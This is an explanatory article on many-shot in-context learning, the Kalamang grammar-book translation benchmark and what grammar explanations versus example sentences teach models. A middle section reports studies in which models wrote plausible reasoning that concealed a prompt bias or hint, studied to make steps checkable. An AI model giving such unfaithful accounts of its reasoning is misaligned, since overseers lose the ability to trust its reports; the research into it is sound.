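# Many-shot in-context learning: what models learn from long contexts and what short, isolated steps lose

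## In-context learning and steps that see only part of the material

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next, and most of what the model can do comes from them. A model can also learn a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Its effect lasts for only one call, so the user has to send the examples or instructions again with the next one.

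*Structured Prompting* (2022), an early attempt to fit a thousand examples into a prompt, sets out the usual recipe. The user writes each solved instance of the task in the same template, joins them together and puts the unsolved instance at the end. Here is a small invented prompt of this kind, for sorting customers' messages to a bank:

```
Message: I added £20 to my card an hour ago and it never arrived.
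Intent: top up failed

Message: My wallet is gone and my bank card was in it.
Intent: lost or stolen card

Message: The app shows an error whenever I try to add money.
Intent:
```

The first two messages, with their intents, are the examples, or shots. The third is the question. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "top up failed", although nobody has explained what an intent is or that the answer should be a few words in lower case. If d₁ to d_N are the examples and x is the new message, the answer is the label c with the highest probability P(c | d₁, …, d_N, x). But if the bank has 75 other intents, the model can't learn their names from these two examples.

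### How much fits in a prompt

Models read text in units called tokens, and Google equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, so it limits how many examples a user can supply. Token counts depend on the model as well as the text. In *FinLifeBench* (2026), a test built from long banking dialogues, the same prompt came to 125,000 tokens for Claude models, 72,000 for GPT models and 64,000 for Qwen models. Two context windows with the same number of tokens can therefore hold quite different amounts of text.

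GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Windows of that size typically held 5 to 100 examples, according to *Structured Prompting*, and "few-shot" became the usual name for the method. Windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the inexpensive Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-tier Google model, also has a million, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Models with downloadable weights vary more. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,000 tokens for MiniMax M2.7, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and a million for GLM 5.2. For comparison, it counts about 753,000 tokens in *War and Peace*.

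To turn windows into numbers of examples one needs the length of an example. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured it for several datasets. An example from Banking-77, a collection of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 intents, averages 27.4 tokens including its label and formatting. An example from SAMSum, which pairs conversations with summaries, averages 167.9. Dividing gives these rounded upper limits (a real prompt also needs room for instructions, the question and the answer):

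| Window in tokens | A model with that window | Banking-77 examples | SAMSum examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | GPT-3 | 75 | 12 |
| 4,000 | Llama 2 | 150 | 24 |
| 80,000 | Llama 2, adapted for long input | 2,900 | 480 |
| 128,000 | GPT-4o | 4,700 | 760 |
| 1,000,000 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 36,000 | 6,000 |

The full Banking-77 training set of 10,003 examples is about 274,000 tokens long and fits in a million-token window. SAMSum's 14,732 examples would take about 2.5 million tokens, which is too many for that window.

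### From few-shot to many-shot

Once context windows reached hundreds of thousands of tokens, researchers could put into a prompt the data they would earlier have used for fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights). A 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind named this practice many-shot in-context learning. Later papers, such as *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), credit that study and work by Bertsch and colleagues with showing large gains over few-shot prompts.

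According to VentureBeat, the DeepMind study used prompts with up to 8,192 examples for tasks including mathematical problems, question answering, judging whether a solution is correct, planning, sentiment analysis and translation into languages with little written material. Gemini Pro set new records on Kurdish and Tamil translation and matched fine-tuned models at summarising. Across the tasks, it did best only when the examples filled hundreds of thousands of tokens.

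Two of the study's experiments suggest different roles for the examples in a prompt. In one, the researchers reversed the labels of a sentiment dataset. A few examples were not enough to overcome what the model had absorbed in training, but with many, accuracy climbed close to its level on the ordinary labels. The model must have learned the reversed labels from the prompt, since they contradicted its training. In the other experiment, the researchers filled the prompt with problems but left out the solutions, and found that this could also reduce the need for examples written by people. They hypothesized that such a prompt helps a model focus on knowledge it already has. If so, part of the gain from a long prompt comes from reminding the model of what it knows, and a much shorter prompt might achieve the same effect.

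Many-shot prompts have since become a standard test for long-context models. The version in *Learning how to Forget* (2026) replaces class names with numbers, so a model can learn what each number means only from the examples. With 151 classes, that takes at least 151 examples. In most of the paper's other tasks, the examples only show the format of the answer, which a model can learn from a handful of them.

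Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, calls many-shot learning "one of the most unique capabilities unlocked by long context models". Its main example is Gemini learning to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences in the prompt. Belcak and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of long contexts in general, although they grant that their evidence does not rule out tasks for which a long context helps. Many-shot learning looks like a good candidate for such a task. The disagreement matters both for checking a model's work and for cost. An application with tens of millions of requests a day pays for the examples in every request, although storing the processed prompt for reuse lowers the bill.

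### Why anyone isolates the steps

Models answer hard questions better when they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A person can check that reasoning by reading the steps only if the steps are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Two papers from 2023 gave reasons to doubt that they are. Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote plausible justifications for answers that a bias in the prompt had produced, without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes in it, and the final answer often stayed the same.

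An isolated step is a model call that receives only a small piece of the material and its own question. A person can check the step without reading the others, because its entire input fits on one page. Conclusions from earlier steps also cannot influence its answer, because they are not in its input.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of isolating steps. They used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. In their most isolated method, factored decomposition, the model first reads the question and writes a list of simpler subquestions. It answers each subquestion in a separate call that contains only that subquestion. The model then gets the answers back, fills them into any subquestions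 that depended on them, revises the list and sends out the next batch, until it signals that it has enough. In a last call, it reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and picks a choice. For example, when asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model found the first date (1996) in one call and the second (2004) in another, and neither call included the question of which band formed first.

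The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one call.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
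| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column nearly separates the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of isolation, but the factored method also differs in drafting its list before it has any answers. Most of the response to planted mistakes comes from the format. The format does not explain resistance to a suggested answer, because subquestions written in one call did worse on that test than a plain chain of thought, and only separate calls reduced the damage. The remaining 9.2 points probably come from the first and last calls, which still see the user's message.

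Isolating the steps lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with the same format in one call. A prompt with examples but no written reasoning scored 79.7%. Chain of thought improved on that by 6.3 points and the isolated version by 2.1, about a third as much. The researchers saw one way this loss happens. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, got no usable answer, and asked it again. The results with planted mistakes can also be read less favorably, because an answer that depends on its steps also depends on any errors in them.

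Another test put the bias into the examples by making "A" the correct choice in every one. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points without written reasoning, but changed by less than 3 points with each of the three reasoning methods. Examples in a prompt can also teach unwanted behaviour.

The study tested one model on four sets of short questions, and the researchers could not directly observe how it reached its answers. Newer models still show the faults that prompted the work. *Lie to Me* (2026) planted hints in questions for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that about a quarter of the answers influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had put the share at 61%, though with subtler hints and a stricter definition of acknowledgement. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from written reasoning and found that this hardly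 ever changed Grok-4's answer, though the paper concedes that a model with several independent routes to an answer would give the same result. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites a growing body of work in which models appear to settle on an answer first and write the justification afterwards. These findings all concern single chains of thought, so they support looking for a remedy but do not show how well separate calls would work in a current model.

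In the 2023 design, every isolated call began with instructions and a few solved examples. The researchers withheld the original question from each step, along with everything from the other steps except earlier answers copied into its subquestion. They could still include the teaching material in every prompt because it was small. This doesn't work with 36,000 examples or a 500-page grammar, because a step that includes all of it is no longer small.

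### Four ways to give a step its material

The strictest arrangement cuts the material into fixed slices in advance and gives each step only one slice and its question, so the step cannot use anything outside that slice. For example, a 4,000-token slice of Banking-77 holds about 150 examples for 77 intents. If the intents were equally common and the slice random, about 11 of them would not appear in it, and the step could not learn those labels from its slice.

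With retrieval, a search procedure searches the whole store for the few examples or passages most relevant to the question. Among other methods, Bertsch and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the question. The call that answers the question is as small as before and includes no earlier conclusions. But its contents now depend on all the material, and the selection can largely determine the answer, for example when all five retrieved examples have the same label. Anyone checking the step therefore has to check the selection too. *Refract ICL* (2025) asks whether careful selection is still worth the trouble when thousands of examples fit in the window.

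Reading on demand with carried notes gives up more. The material sits in files, and the model opens the parts it selects. Before the context grows long, the model writes a short text from which a fresh call continues. In the most extreme version that Belcak and colleagues tried, a new call takes over after every action. Each call is short, and people can read the notes. But the notes carry earlier findings forward, including any early wrong conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues passed on much less, since a separate call could see only the earlier answers already written into its own subquestion.

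In the remaining arrangement, an earlier process condenses all the examples into a lesson, such as a page of rules, and each step receives that lesson with its own question. Each step is still isolated from the others and their answers. A mistake in the lesson reaches every step, but if the lesson is written in words, a person needs to find the mistake only once. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead condenses the examples to between a third and an eighth of their original length, as numerical representations inside the model that a person cannot read and correct.

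### Three questions for every case

One way to test whether a task needs many examples is to give the same model a few, then many, and see whether accuracy keeps rising. If a few examples work as well as many, a fixed subset is enough. If accuracy does keep rising, the cause may be that a larger set is more likely to include the two or three examples that suit a given question, in which case retrieving those examples is enough.

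A model can learn some things from a single example, such as the label for a lost card. Others require comparing examples, such as a word ending that makes sense only after a reader has seen it in twenty sentences. To test whether examples must be read together, one can have a model process them in separate groups and measure what it fails to learn. Carrying notes from one group to the next is a middle case, because the model reads the groups in sequence and only the notes connect them.

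In principle, the examples don't have to be in the same call as the question, since a fine-tuned model answers without any examples in its prompt. To test whether this holds without changing the weights, one process can read all the examples and write a condensed lesson, which a separate call then uses to answer the question. The long context has to be present at the time of answering only if this method fails on a task that requires many examples to be read together.

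## Kalamang: translating a language from one grammar book

About 130 people speak Kalamang. They live in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, just off western New Guinea in eastern Indonesia. When the linguist Eline Visser described the language in her doctoral thesis, *A grammar of Kalamang* (2020), all of its speakers were over 30 and children were not learning it from their parents. She expected it to die out within about 50 years.

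The thesis is based on eleven months of fieldwork and more than 15 hours of recorded speech. The open-access edition, *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser 2022), illustrates the rules with more than 1,000 examples and comes with a dictionary of 2,700 entries and an archive of recordings. Its 547 pages cover topics from word stress to the way people tell stories. Visser wrote it for linguists, and it does not teach the language step by step as a textbook would.

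Models get most of their training text from the web, where a language as small as Kalamang hardly appears. Kalamang also has no close relative with many speakers, as NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* explains, so a model can't rely on knowledge of a related language. A model that translates Kalamang well should therefore have learned it almost entirely from its prompt.

Some Kalamang material is on the web, though. The grammar's source files are on GitHub, and the test sentences have been online since November 2020 as examples in Visser's dictionary. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, argue that this does little harm because models translate so badly without help. With no Kalamang material in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 out of 100 when translating into Kalamang and 12.7 into English. It translated a sentence that means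 "He has a kidney-disease" as "You are very kind." But a newer model needs the same check, because it may have seen more Kalamang in training.

### What a translator has to work out

Linguists print examples with a gloss, a line that gives the meaning of each part of the sentence. Here is one from the grammar, with the gloss spelled out:

```
Kalamang:     bal   se        sor=at        koraru
Gloss:        dog   already   fish=OBJECT   bite
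Translation:  The dog has bitten the fish.
```

In ordinary spelling this is "Bal se sorat koraru". The verb comes last, the ending -at marks the fish as the thing bitten, and "se" shows that the event has already happened. To write "The fish has bitten the dog", a translator would have to swap the two nouns and move -at to the word for "dog".

A translator working into English has to supply information that Kalamang leaves out. It has no articles, its verbs do not change for past or future, and one pronoun covers "he", "she" and "it". Words can also be hard to look up because their forms change. The word for snake is "kip", but "my snake" is "kiwan", because a final p turns into w before an ending that starts with a vowel. A search for "kip" would miss "kiwan".

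### The benchmark and its human learner

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, turned this material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). They obtained the Kalamang-speaking community's permission to use the data. A model receives some or all of the grammar, a word list and a set of parallel sentences. It then translates 50 sentences from English into Kalamang and another 50 from Kalamang into English.

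Several later papers, including *Cartridges* (2025), count 375 parallel sentences rather than the 400 or so in Google's guide. These sentences are a small part of the prompt. Aycock and colleagues, counting in units close to words, put the book at 99,600, the word list at 9,000 and the parallel sentences at 4,800. The book is longer in a model's own tokens, and they say it needs a context window of more than 200,000 tokens. The benchmark's creators therefore also prepared extracts, including one of about 100,000 tokens with the chapters they considered most important for translation.

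MTOB scores translations from 0 to 100 using chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the short runs of characters they share.

Garrett Tanzer, the first author, provided the human baseline. He read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, consulting the parallel sentences and the internet as he went. There was no native-speaker score, which would have been an unfair target for anyone working only from these materials. None of the models in the original study matched Tanzer, though Claude 2 came closest.

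### What Google claimed

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, with a context window that could hold the whole book. According to the model's technical report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, Gemini learned to translate from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, highlighted the result in a separate post.

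The claim covers only translation into Kalamang, and the person in the comparison was one learner with a few weeks' practice. The result also doesn't show that the longer prompt caused the improvement over Claude 2, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was a different, newer model and might have done better with the same extract. Separating the two effects would require testing one model with part of the book and then with all of it. NLP News called the result impressive but suggested comparing it with two cheaper methods, fine-tuning and retrieval.

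One sceptic quoted by Slator asked whether any of the about 200 people who could judge the translations had seen them. According to Aycock and colleagues, the person who rated the model's output for Google was the human learner from the benchmark. He was not fluent in Kalamang, and he also rated his own translations.

### Weak points in the measurement

Aycock and colleagues mainly found that models learned mostly from the book's example sentences, but they also criticised the test. They considered 50 short, easy sentences per direction too few for broad conclusions. If chrF scores for single sentences typically fall about 20 points above or below their average, the average of 50 sentences has a standard error of nearly 3 points. According to research they cite, it also takes a difference of about 3 points for more than 90% of people to agree that one system is better than another, so smaller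 differences mean little on this test.

To see how easy the sentences were, the researchers used Google Translate to put them into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, then tested Gemini on those versions. Gemini scored far above 50 on them, while its best results for Kalamang stayed below 50. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since machine-translated text tends to be plain and predictable, but it still suggests that Gemini's command of Kalamang was well short of its command of a major language.

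Aycock and colleagues objected that chrF ignores word order, so they switched to chrF++, which also counts shared words and pairs of neighbouring words. The switch makes little difference when a translation swaps the subject and object. If the reference is "The dog has bitten the fish" and a model writes "The fish has bitten the dog", the translation scores 78 out of 100 on the usual form of chrF and 76 on chrF++. Automatic scoring can also penalise a reasonable answer. Gemini lost points for translating the Kalamang pronoun as "He/She" because the reference had "He".

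The human baseline also has problems. Tanzer may have learned more Kalamang from the test sentences as he worked through them, whereas a model starts afresh with each one. He could also use the internet. Both would have raised his score, which makes it more impressive for a model to match him. The ratings are harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether he would rate himself too generously or too strictly.

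Some of these faults are hard to fix. Aycock and colleagues merged the two test sets into one of 100 sentences, but could not recruit proficient speakers to judge the results. A much larger test would also be expensive, because every prompt would include the whole book.

The sample translations give a better idea of the quality than a score does. One reference translation is "There are two fibre boats there, which one is Dian's grandfather's? The red one." With the whole book in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash missed that there were two boats but got nearly everything else right. It translated a sentence about a man with kidney disease as "He/She is not sick", the opposite of its meaning.

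### Later scores

MTOB is still used to test long contexts. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models, Maverick and Scout, and gave Scout's context window as 10 million tokens. Meta's *Llama 4* reports their MTOB results, and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* identifies the measure as chrF. The table lists these results with those of Aycock and colleagues and a 2026 result from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, discussed below. The chrF++ scores are not directly comparable with the others.

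| Model | Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 11.0 | 12.7 | chrF++ |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Whole book, word list, parallel sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 | chrF++ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Half the book | 54.0 | 46.4 | chrF |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Whole book | 50.8 | 46.7 | chrF |
| Llama 4 Scout | Half the book | 42.2 | 36.6 | chrF |
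| Llama 4 Scout | Whole book | 39.7 | 36.3 | chrF |
| Qwen3-4B with extra training | A few retrieved entries and passages | 34.6 | 38.4 | chrF |

The Llama results compare the same model reading half the book and then all of it, a comparison that was missing in 2024. Both Llama models scored 2.5 to 3.2 points lower into Kalamang with the whole book than with half, and their scores into English barely moved. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese long-context model, gives a similar result for a different model, Qwen-Long, which scored 16.55 without the book, 48.48 with half of it and 45.94 with all of it. With so few test sentences, each of these drops could be chance, but none of the three models shows any sign of a gain from the whole book. The length of the half suggests that it was the extract of the most useful chapters. If so, someone had already selected what the model needed, and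 the results don't show that an arbitrary half would do as well.

Meta's figures come from its own internal runs, and few other developers have published MTOB scores. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* lists developers' earlier results for the models on its leaderboard, and only the two Llama models have MTOB scores. The leaderboard itself uses other tests. None of the models in the table is among today's strongest, so the scores don't show how well a current model would translate Kalamang.

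*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 503 multiple-choice questions, including 20 about translating Kalamang or Zhuang. These 20 come with a median of 132,000 words of material each. Human experts who could search the files got 75% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing, and took a median of 5.4 minutes. The researchers had already removed questions that a reviewer could answer in under three minutes. Five minutes is too short to learn a language, so the experts must have looked up what each question required. A model could presumably do the same, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it learned the language from the whole text.

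*Cartridges* and *SIEVE* (2026) both use Kalamang to test ways of storing the material in a more compact form than a long prompt. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) moves the test to Kanuri, using a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitised before. The researchers scanned and corrected it, so the models could not have read that text in training. The grammar fills more than 300,000 tokens and yielded 2,001 parallel sentences, several times as many as the Kalamang set.

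Two studies from 2026 do without the long prompt. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) uses passages retrieved from the grammar to generate synthetic training sentences. Its best chrF++ score from Kalamang into English was 21.48. This was an improvement of 8.8 points, but the score was still less than half that of Gemini 1.5 Flash with the book in its prompt.

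Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. For each sentence, they retrieved two dictionary entries per word, up to five parallel sentences and two passages of grammar. They matched words to entries by the letters the two share in order, which tolerates changed endings better than a search for whole words. Given these prompts, Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, scored 25.6 when translating into Kalamang. The researchers then trained it to use such material in other languages, rewarding translations with a high chrF. Its score into Kalamang rose to 34.6 without any training on that language.

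When translating into Kalamang with prompts of a few thousand tokens, this model came within about 5 points of Llama 4 Scout, a 109-billion-weight model given the whole book. It scored about 2 points higher than Scout when translating into English. The two teams may not have used exactly the same test sentences, and Scout had no comparable training in how to use a grammar and dictionary. The comparison shows that a model can reach scores in this range without the whole book in its prompt, but it can't show how much Scout's own scores would drop with a short prompt.

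## What in the grammar book did the teaching

A grammar book explains a language's rules in prose and illustrates them with translated example sentences. A model with the book in its prompt could be applying the rules or copying words and patterns from the examples. Aycock and colleagues tested which it was doing by giving the same model the explanations and the examples separately.

### Splitting the book

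The researchers used the book's layout to separate its glossed sentences and translated words and phrases (the parallel part) from everything else (the explanation). The parallel part was less than a fifth of the text. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated 100 sentences in each direction with the whole book, one of the two parts, or no material in its prompt. In another test, a program picked a few sentence pairs from the book for each test sentence. The lengths below are in units close to words, and the scores are chrF++.

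| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Its parallel sentences | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Its explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Five retrieved pairs per word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The parallel part did as well as the whole book for translation into English, but the whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, slightly more than the difference of about 3 points that most people would notice. Part of that advantage came from layout. When the researchers labelled each line of the glossed sentences as Kalamang, gloss or English, the score into Kalamang was 33.7, less than a point below the whole book's.

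The explanations alone still doubled the scores that Gemini got with no material. Some of that gain probably came from vocabulary, because the prose quotes Kalamang words along with their meanings. For example, one passage derives "lenget" (villager) from "leng" (village). But the test also put the explanations at a disadvantage, because the prose keeps referring to numbered examples that the split had removed. Comparing the whole book with its parallel part is therefore a fairer test of what the explanations add.

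The scoring also favours vocabulary over grammar. Swapping the subject and object lowers the chrF++ score only slightly, so a model that learned from the book which noun is the object would gain few points. Many of the test sentences are only a few words long, which leaves few chances to get the grammar wrong. The explanations added little to the score on these sentences, but Gemini may still have learned some grammar from them.

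Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model in the study that could fit the whole book in its context window. The researchers chose it over the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro because it cost less. They also tested the two parts of the book on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with a shorter context window, and got the same ranking. Llama scored 22.1 when translating into English with the parallel part, 14.3 with the explanations and 12.5 with neither. Its scores for translating into Kalamang were 9.7, 3.3 and 2.7.

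### A prompt of 800 words

For the last row of the table, a retrieval program searched the book's sentence pairs for each word in the sentence to be translated and took the five best matches, which gives up to 30 pairs for a six-word sentence. Like the program that Šnajdr and colleagues used later, it compared texts by the letters they share in order, so it could match a word even if its ending had changed.

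The retrieved pairs were less than 1% as long as the book. With them, Gemini scored 4.5 points higher translating into Kalamang than with the whole book, and one point lower translating into English. When its prompt held all of the book's sentence pairs, about 1,200 without glosses, Gemini scored 26.6 into Kalamang, 12.3 points lower than with the retrieved pairs. The full list included every pair the search could have picked, so the other pairs must have made the useful ones harder to find or use. Into English, Gemini scored about the same with the full list as with the retrieved pairs.

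In the sample translations, Aycock and colleagues found that Gemini, given a short prompt of retrieved pairs, tended to get individual words right but the meaning of the sentence wrong. It translated "The beach at Kambur is long" as "The one on the beach is tall". For the question about which of two boats belonged to Dian's grandfather, it wrote a question about where the grandfather was and added that it was getting dark. With the whole parallel part in its prompt, it got this sentence almost exactly right, including the number of boats. The short prompt wasn't always worse. With the whole book, Gemini wrote that the man with kidney disease was not sick, while with the retrieved pairs it wrote "He is sick". The sample has only seven sentences, all translated into English, and the researchers could not inspect translations into Kalamang because none of them speaks it.

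The highest scores in the study came from longer prompts that added the benchmark's word list and its 400 extra sentence pairs to the book. These scores were 43.7 into Kalamang and 46.1 into English, about 5 and 13 points above the scores with retrieved pairs. The comparison is uneven because the search could use only the sentences in the book. The study did not test a search that also covered the word list and the extra pairs, so it does not show how much of the gap such a search would close.

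It does show that little of the gap depends on the explanations. Adding the same word list and extra pairs to the book's sentence pairs alone gave scores of 40.7 into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. That prompt was 29,400 words long, while the one with the whole book was 113,400. The explanations again added 3 points in one direction and nothing in the other.

### How many of the words the prompt covers

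To explain these differences, the researchers measured coverage, the share of distinct words in the reference translations that appeared anywhere in the prompt. The whole book covers 45.7% of the Kalamang words and 77.0% of the English ones. In a linear fit across 17 prompts, coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. The researchers concluded that the explanations had no significant effect beyond the words they contained.

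Fitting the line again from the published figures gives this formula for translation into Kalamang:

score ≈ 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage in percent

Ten more percentage points of coverage thus go with nearly four more points of chrF++. Gemini scored 34.4 with the whole book, where the formula predicts 31.3, and 22.6 with the explanations alone, where it predicts 27.3.

Three of the 17 settings have no coverage and very low scores, which makes the fit look stronger than it is. Without them, coverage accounts for only 57% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang, although the figure for translation into English hardly changes (84%). The clearest exception is the retrieved pairs, which scored 12.3 points higher than the full list of pairs even though the paper gives both the same coverage, 46.3%. A word has to be in the prompt for the model to learn it there, but how much else is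 in the prompt also matters.

Coverage is a questionable measure for translation into English. The explanations contain 66.3% of the English words in the test because they are written in English. Those words were not new to Gemini, and their appearance in a discussion of verb endings would not show which Kalamang words they translate. Prompts with high coverage also tend to have more sentence pairs, so the effects of coverage and of the number of pairs are hard to separate with these data.

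### Training on the sentences instead

If a model learns mostly from the book's sentence pairs, it might learn as much by training on them, with nothing in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on those pairs. The training took about an hour on one graphics processor.

| Model and material | Into Kalamang | Into English |
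|---|---|---|
| Gemini, whole book in the prompt | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Gemini, all sentence pairs in the prompt | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned on the same pairs | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned with 400 extra pairs | 38.7 | 36.9 |

In translation into Kalamang, the small model came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. In translation into English, it was almost 6 points behind, and the 400 extra pairs closed that gap. So the examples did not need to be in the same call as the question. This worked because NLLB had already learned to translate between about 200 languages. Gemini fine-tuned on the book's sentence pairs scored only 20.2 and 19.3 without any material in its prompt, well below its scores with the same pairs in the prompt.

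### Tasks that reward grammar

A grammar book might still help with tasks that depend more directly on grammar, and the study includes two. In the first, Gemini saw a Kalamang sentence next to a damaged copy and had to pick the original. The copy had two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all its words shuffled. Guessing gives 50%, and Gemini scored 99% or 100% on English versions. In Kalamang, Gemini scored the same with the parallel part of the book as with the whole book, or up to 5 percentage points higher. With the parallel part, it scored up to 18 points higher than with the explanations. No author speaks Kalamang, so some of the damaged sentences may have been grammatical too.

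The second task was glossing. Gemini received a Kalamang sentence already divided into its meaningful units, with the English translation, and had to label each unit. It labelled 21.0% of the units correctly with the explanations alone, 40.1% with the whole book, and 45.4% with the parallel part alone. Adding the explanations to the parallel part lowered accuracy even on this task, although the parallel part includes more than a thousand solved examples of it.

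Aycock and colleagues then replaced the explanations with a description of the grammar based on Grambank, a database in which linguists record the features of languages in a standard form. These features include whether a language has definite articles (Kalamang does not) and whether the subject comes before the verb (in Kalamang, it does). A program turned the entries for Kalamang and English into a 68,400-word text that explains each feature but contains no Kalamang vocabulary.

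This text was useless for translation by itself, but adding it to the parallel part of the book raised translation scores by about half a point. The combination also gave the best results on both grammar tasks. It beat the parallel part alone by up to 3 percentage points at picking the original sentence. In glossing, the gain was 0.7 points, to 46.1%, on a test of only 97 sentences. Aycock and colleagues take these results to show that models can use grammar when the task calls for it and the description has a suitable form. The glossing gain is too small to be strong evidence, so this conclusion depends mostly on the sentence-picking task.

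### The same test in other languages

The researchers repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani to see whether the result holds beyond Kalamang. They used one grammar and a standard set of 1,012 test sentences for each language. The Guarani grammar is slightly longer than the Kalamang book, and the Nepali grammar is less than a third as long. Gemini had already learned some of both languages.

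| Material in the prompt | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Its parallel sentences | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Its explanations | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Five retrieved pairs per word | 43.2 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 43.1 |

For Nepali, nothing made much difference. For Guarani, the whole book lowered the scores by 3 to 4 points, and the explanations alone lowered them by about 7. Retrieved pairs raised them by about 2 to 3. In this experiment the retrieved pairs came from the same collection as the test sentences, not from the grammars, which gave them an advantage in topic and style.

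A newer model gave a similar result for Kalamang. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 40.5 on chrF++ with the grammar, 54.2 with parallel sentences and 55.1 with both. The last two scores are well within each other's margin of error. For Kanuri, native speakers also judged the translations, which was not possible for Kalamang. They compared pairs of translations without knowing that a native speaker had written one of each pair, then translated everything back into English so that an English speaker could check the meaning. On general sentences, GPT-4.1 did somewhat better on fluency and meaning with only the extracted sentences than with the full grammar, but these differences were also within the margin of error. All of its translations were far worse than those of native speakers.

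In the same study, a trained linguist who knew no Kanuri translated 102 of these sentences with the grammar and a dictionary, looking up the relevant sections for each one. His chrF++ score was 16.0, while GPT-4.1 with the extracted sentences scored 15.0, and the judges rated his translations slightly lower than the model's. A reader who understood the explanations got about as little out of them as the model did. Perhaps a grammar written for linguists doesn't contain much of what a translator needs.

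The strongest evidence for using the whole book comes from *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024), which gave GPT-4 Turbo dictionary entries and a few similar sentence pairs in 16 languages, with and without a grammar book. Including the book gave the best score in six languages for translation into English, but the prompt without it was best in 12 for translation out of English. One of the six was Kalamang, where the book raised the score into English from 27.6 to 34.8 but lowered the score out of English from 41.9 to 37.3. For Natugu, it raised the score into English from 9.9 to 23.7. These gains occurred mainly in languages with fewer than a thousand sentence pairs online. However, the books still contained their example sentences, while the prompts without a book had only a few pairs, so the gains could have come from the extra examples and vocabulary, as they seem to have with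 Gemini.

### Whether the right rule was in front of the model

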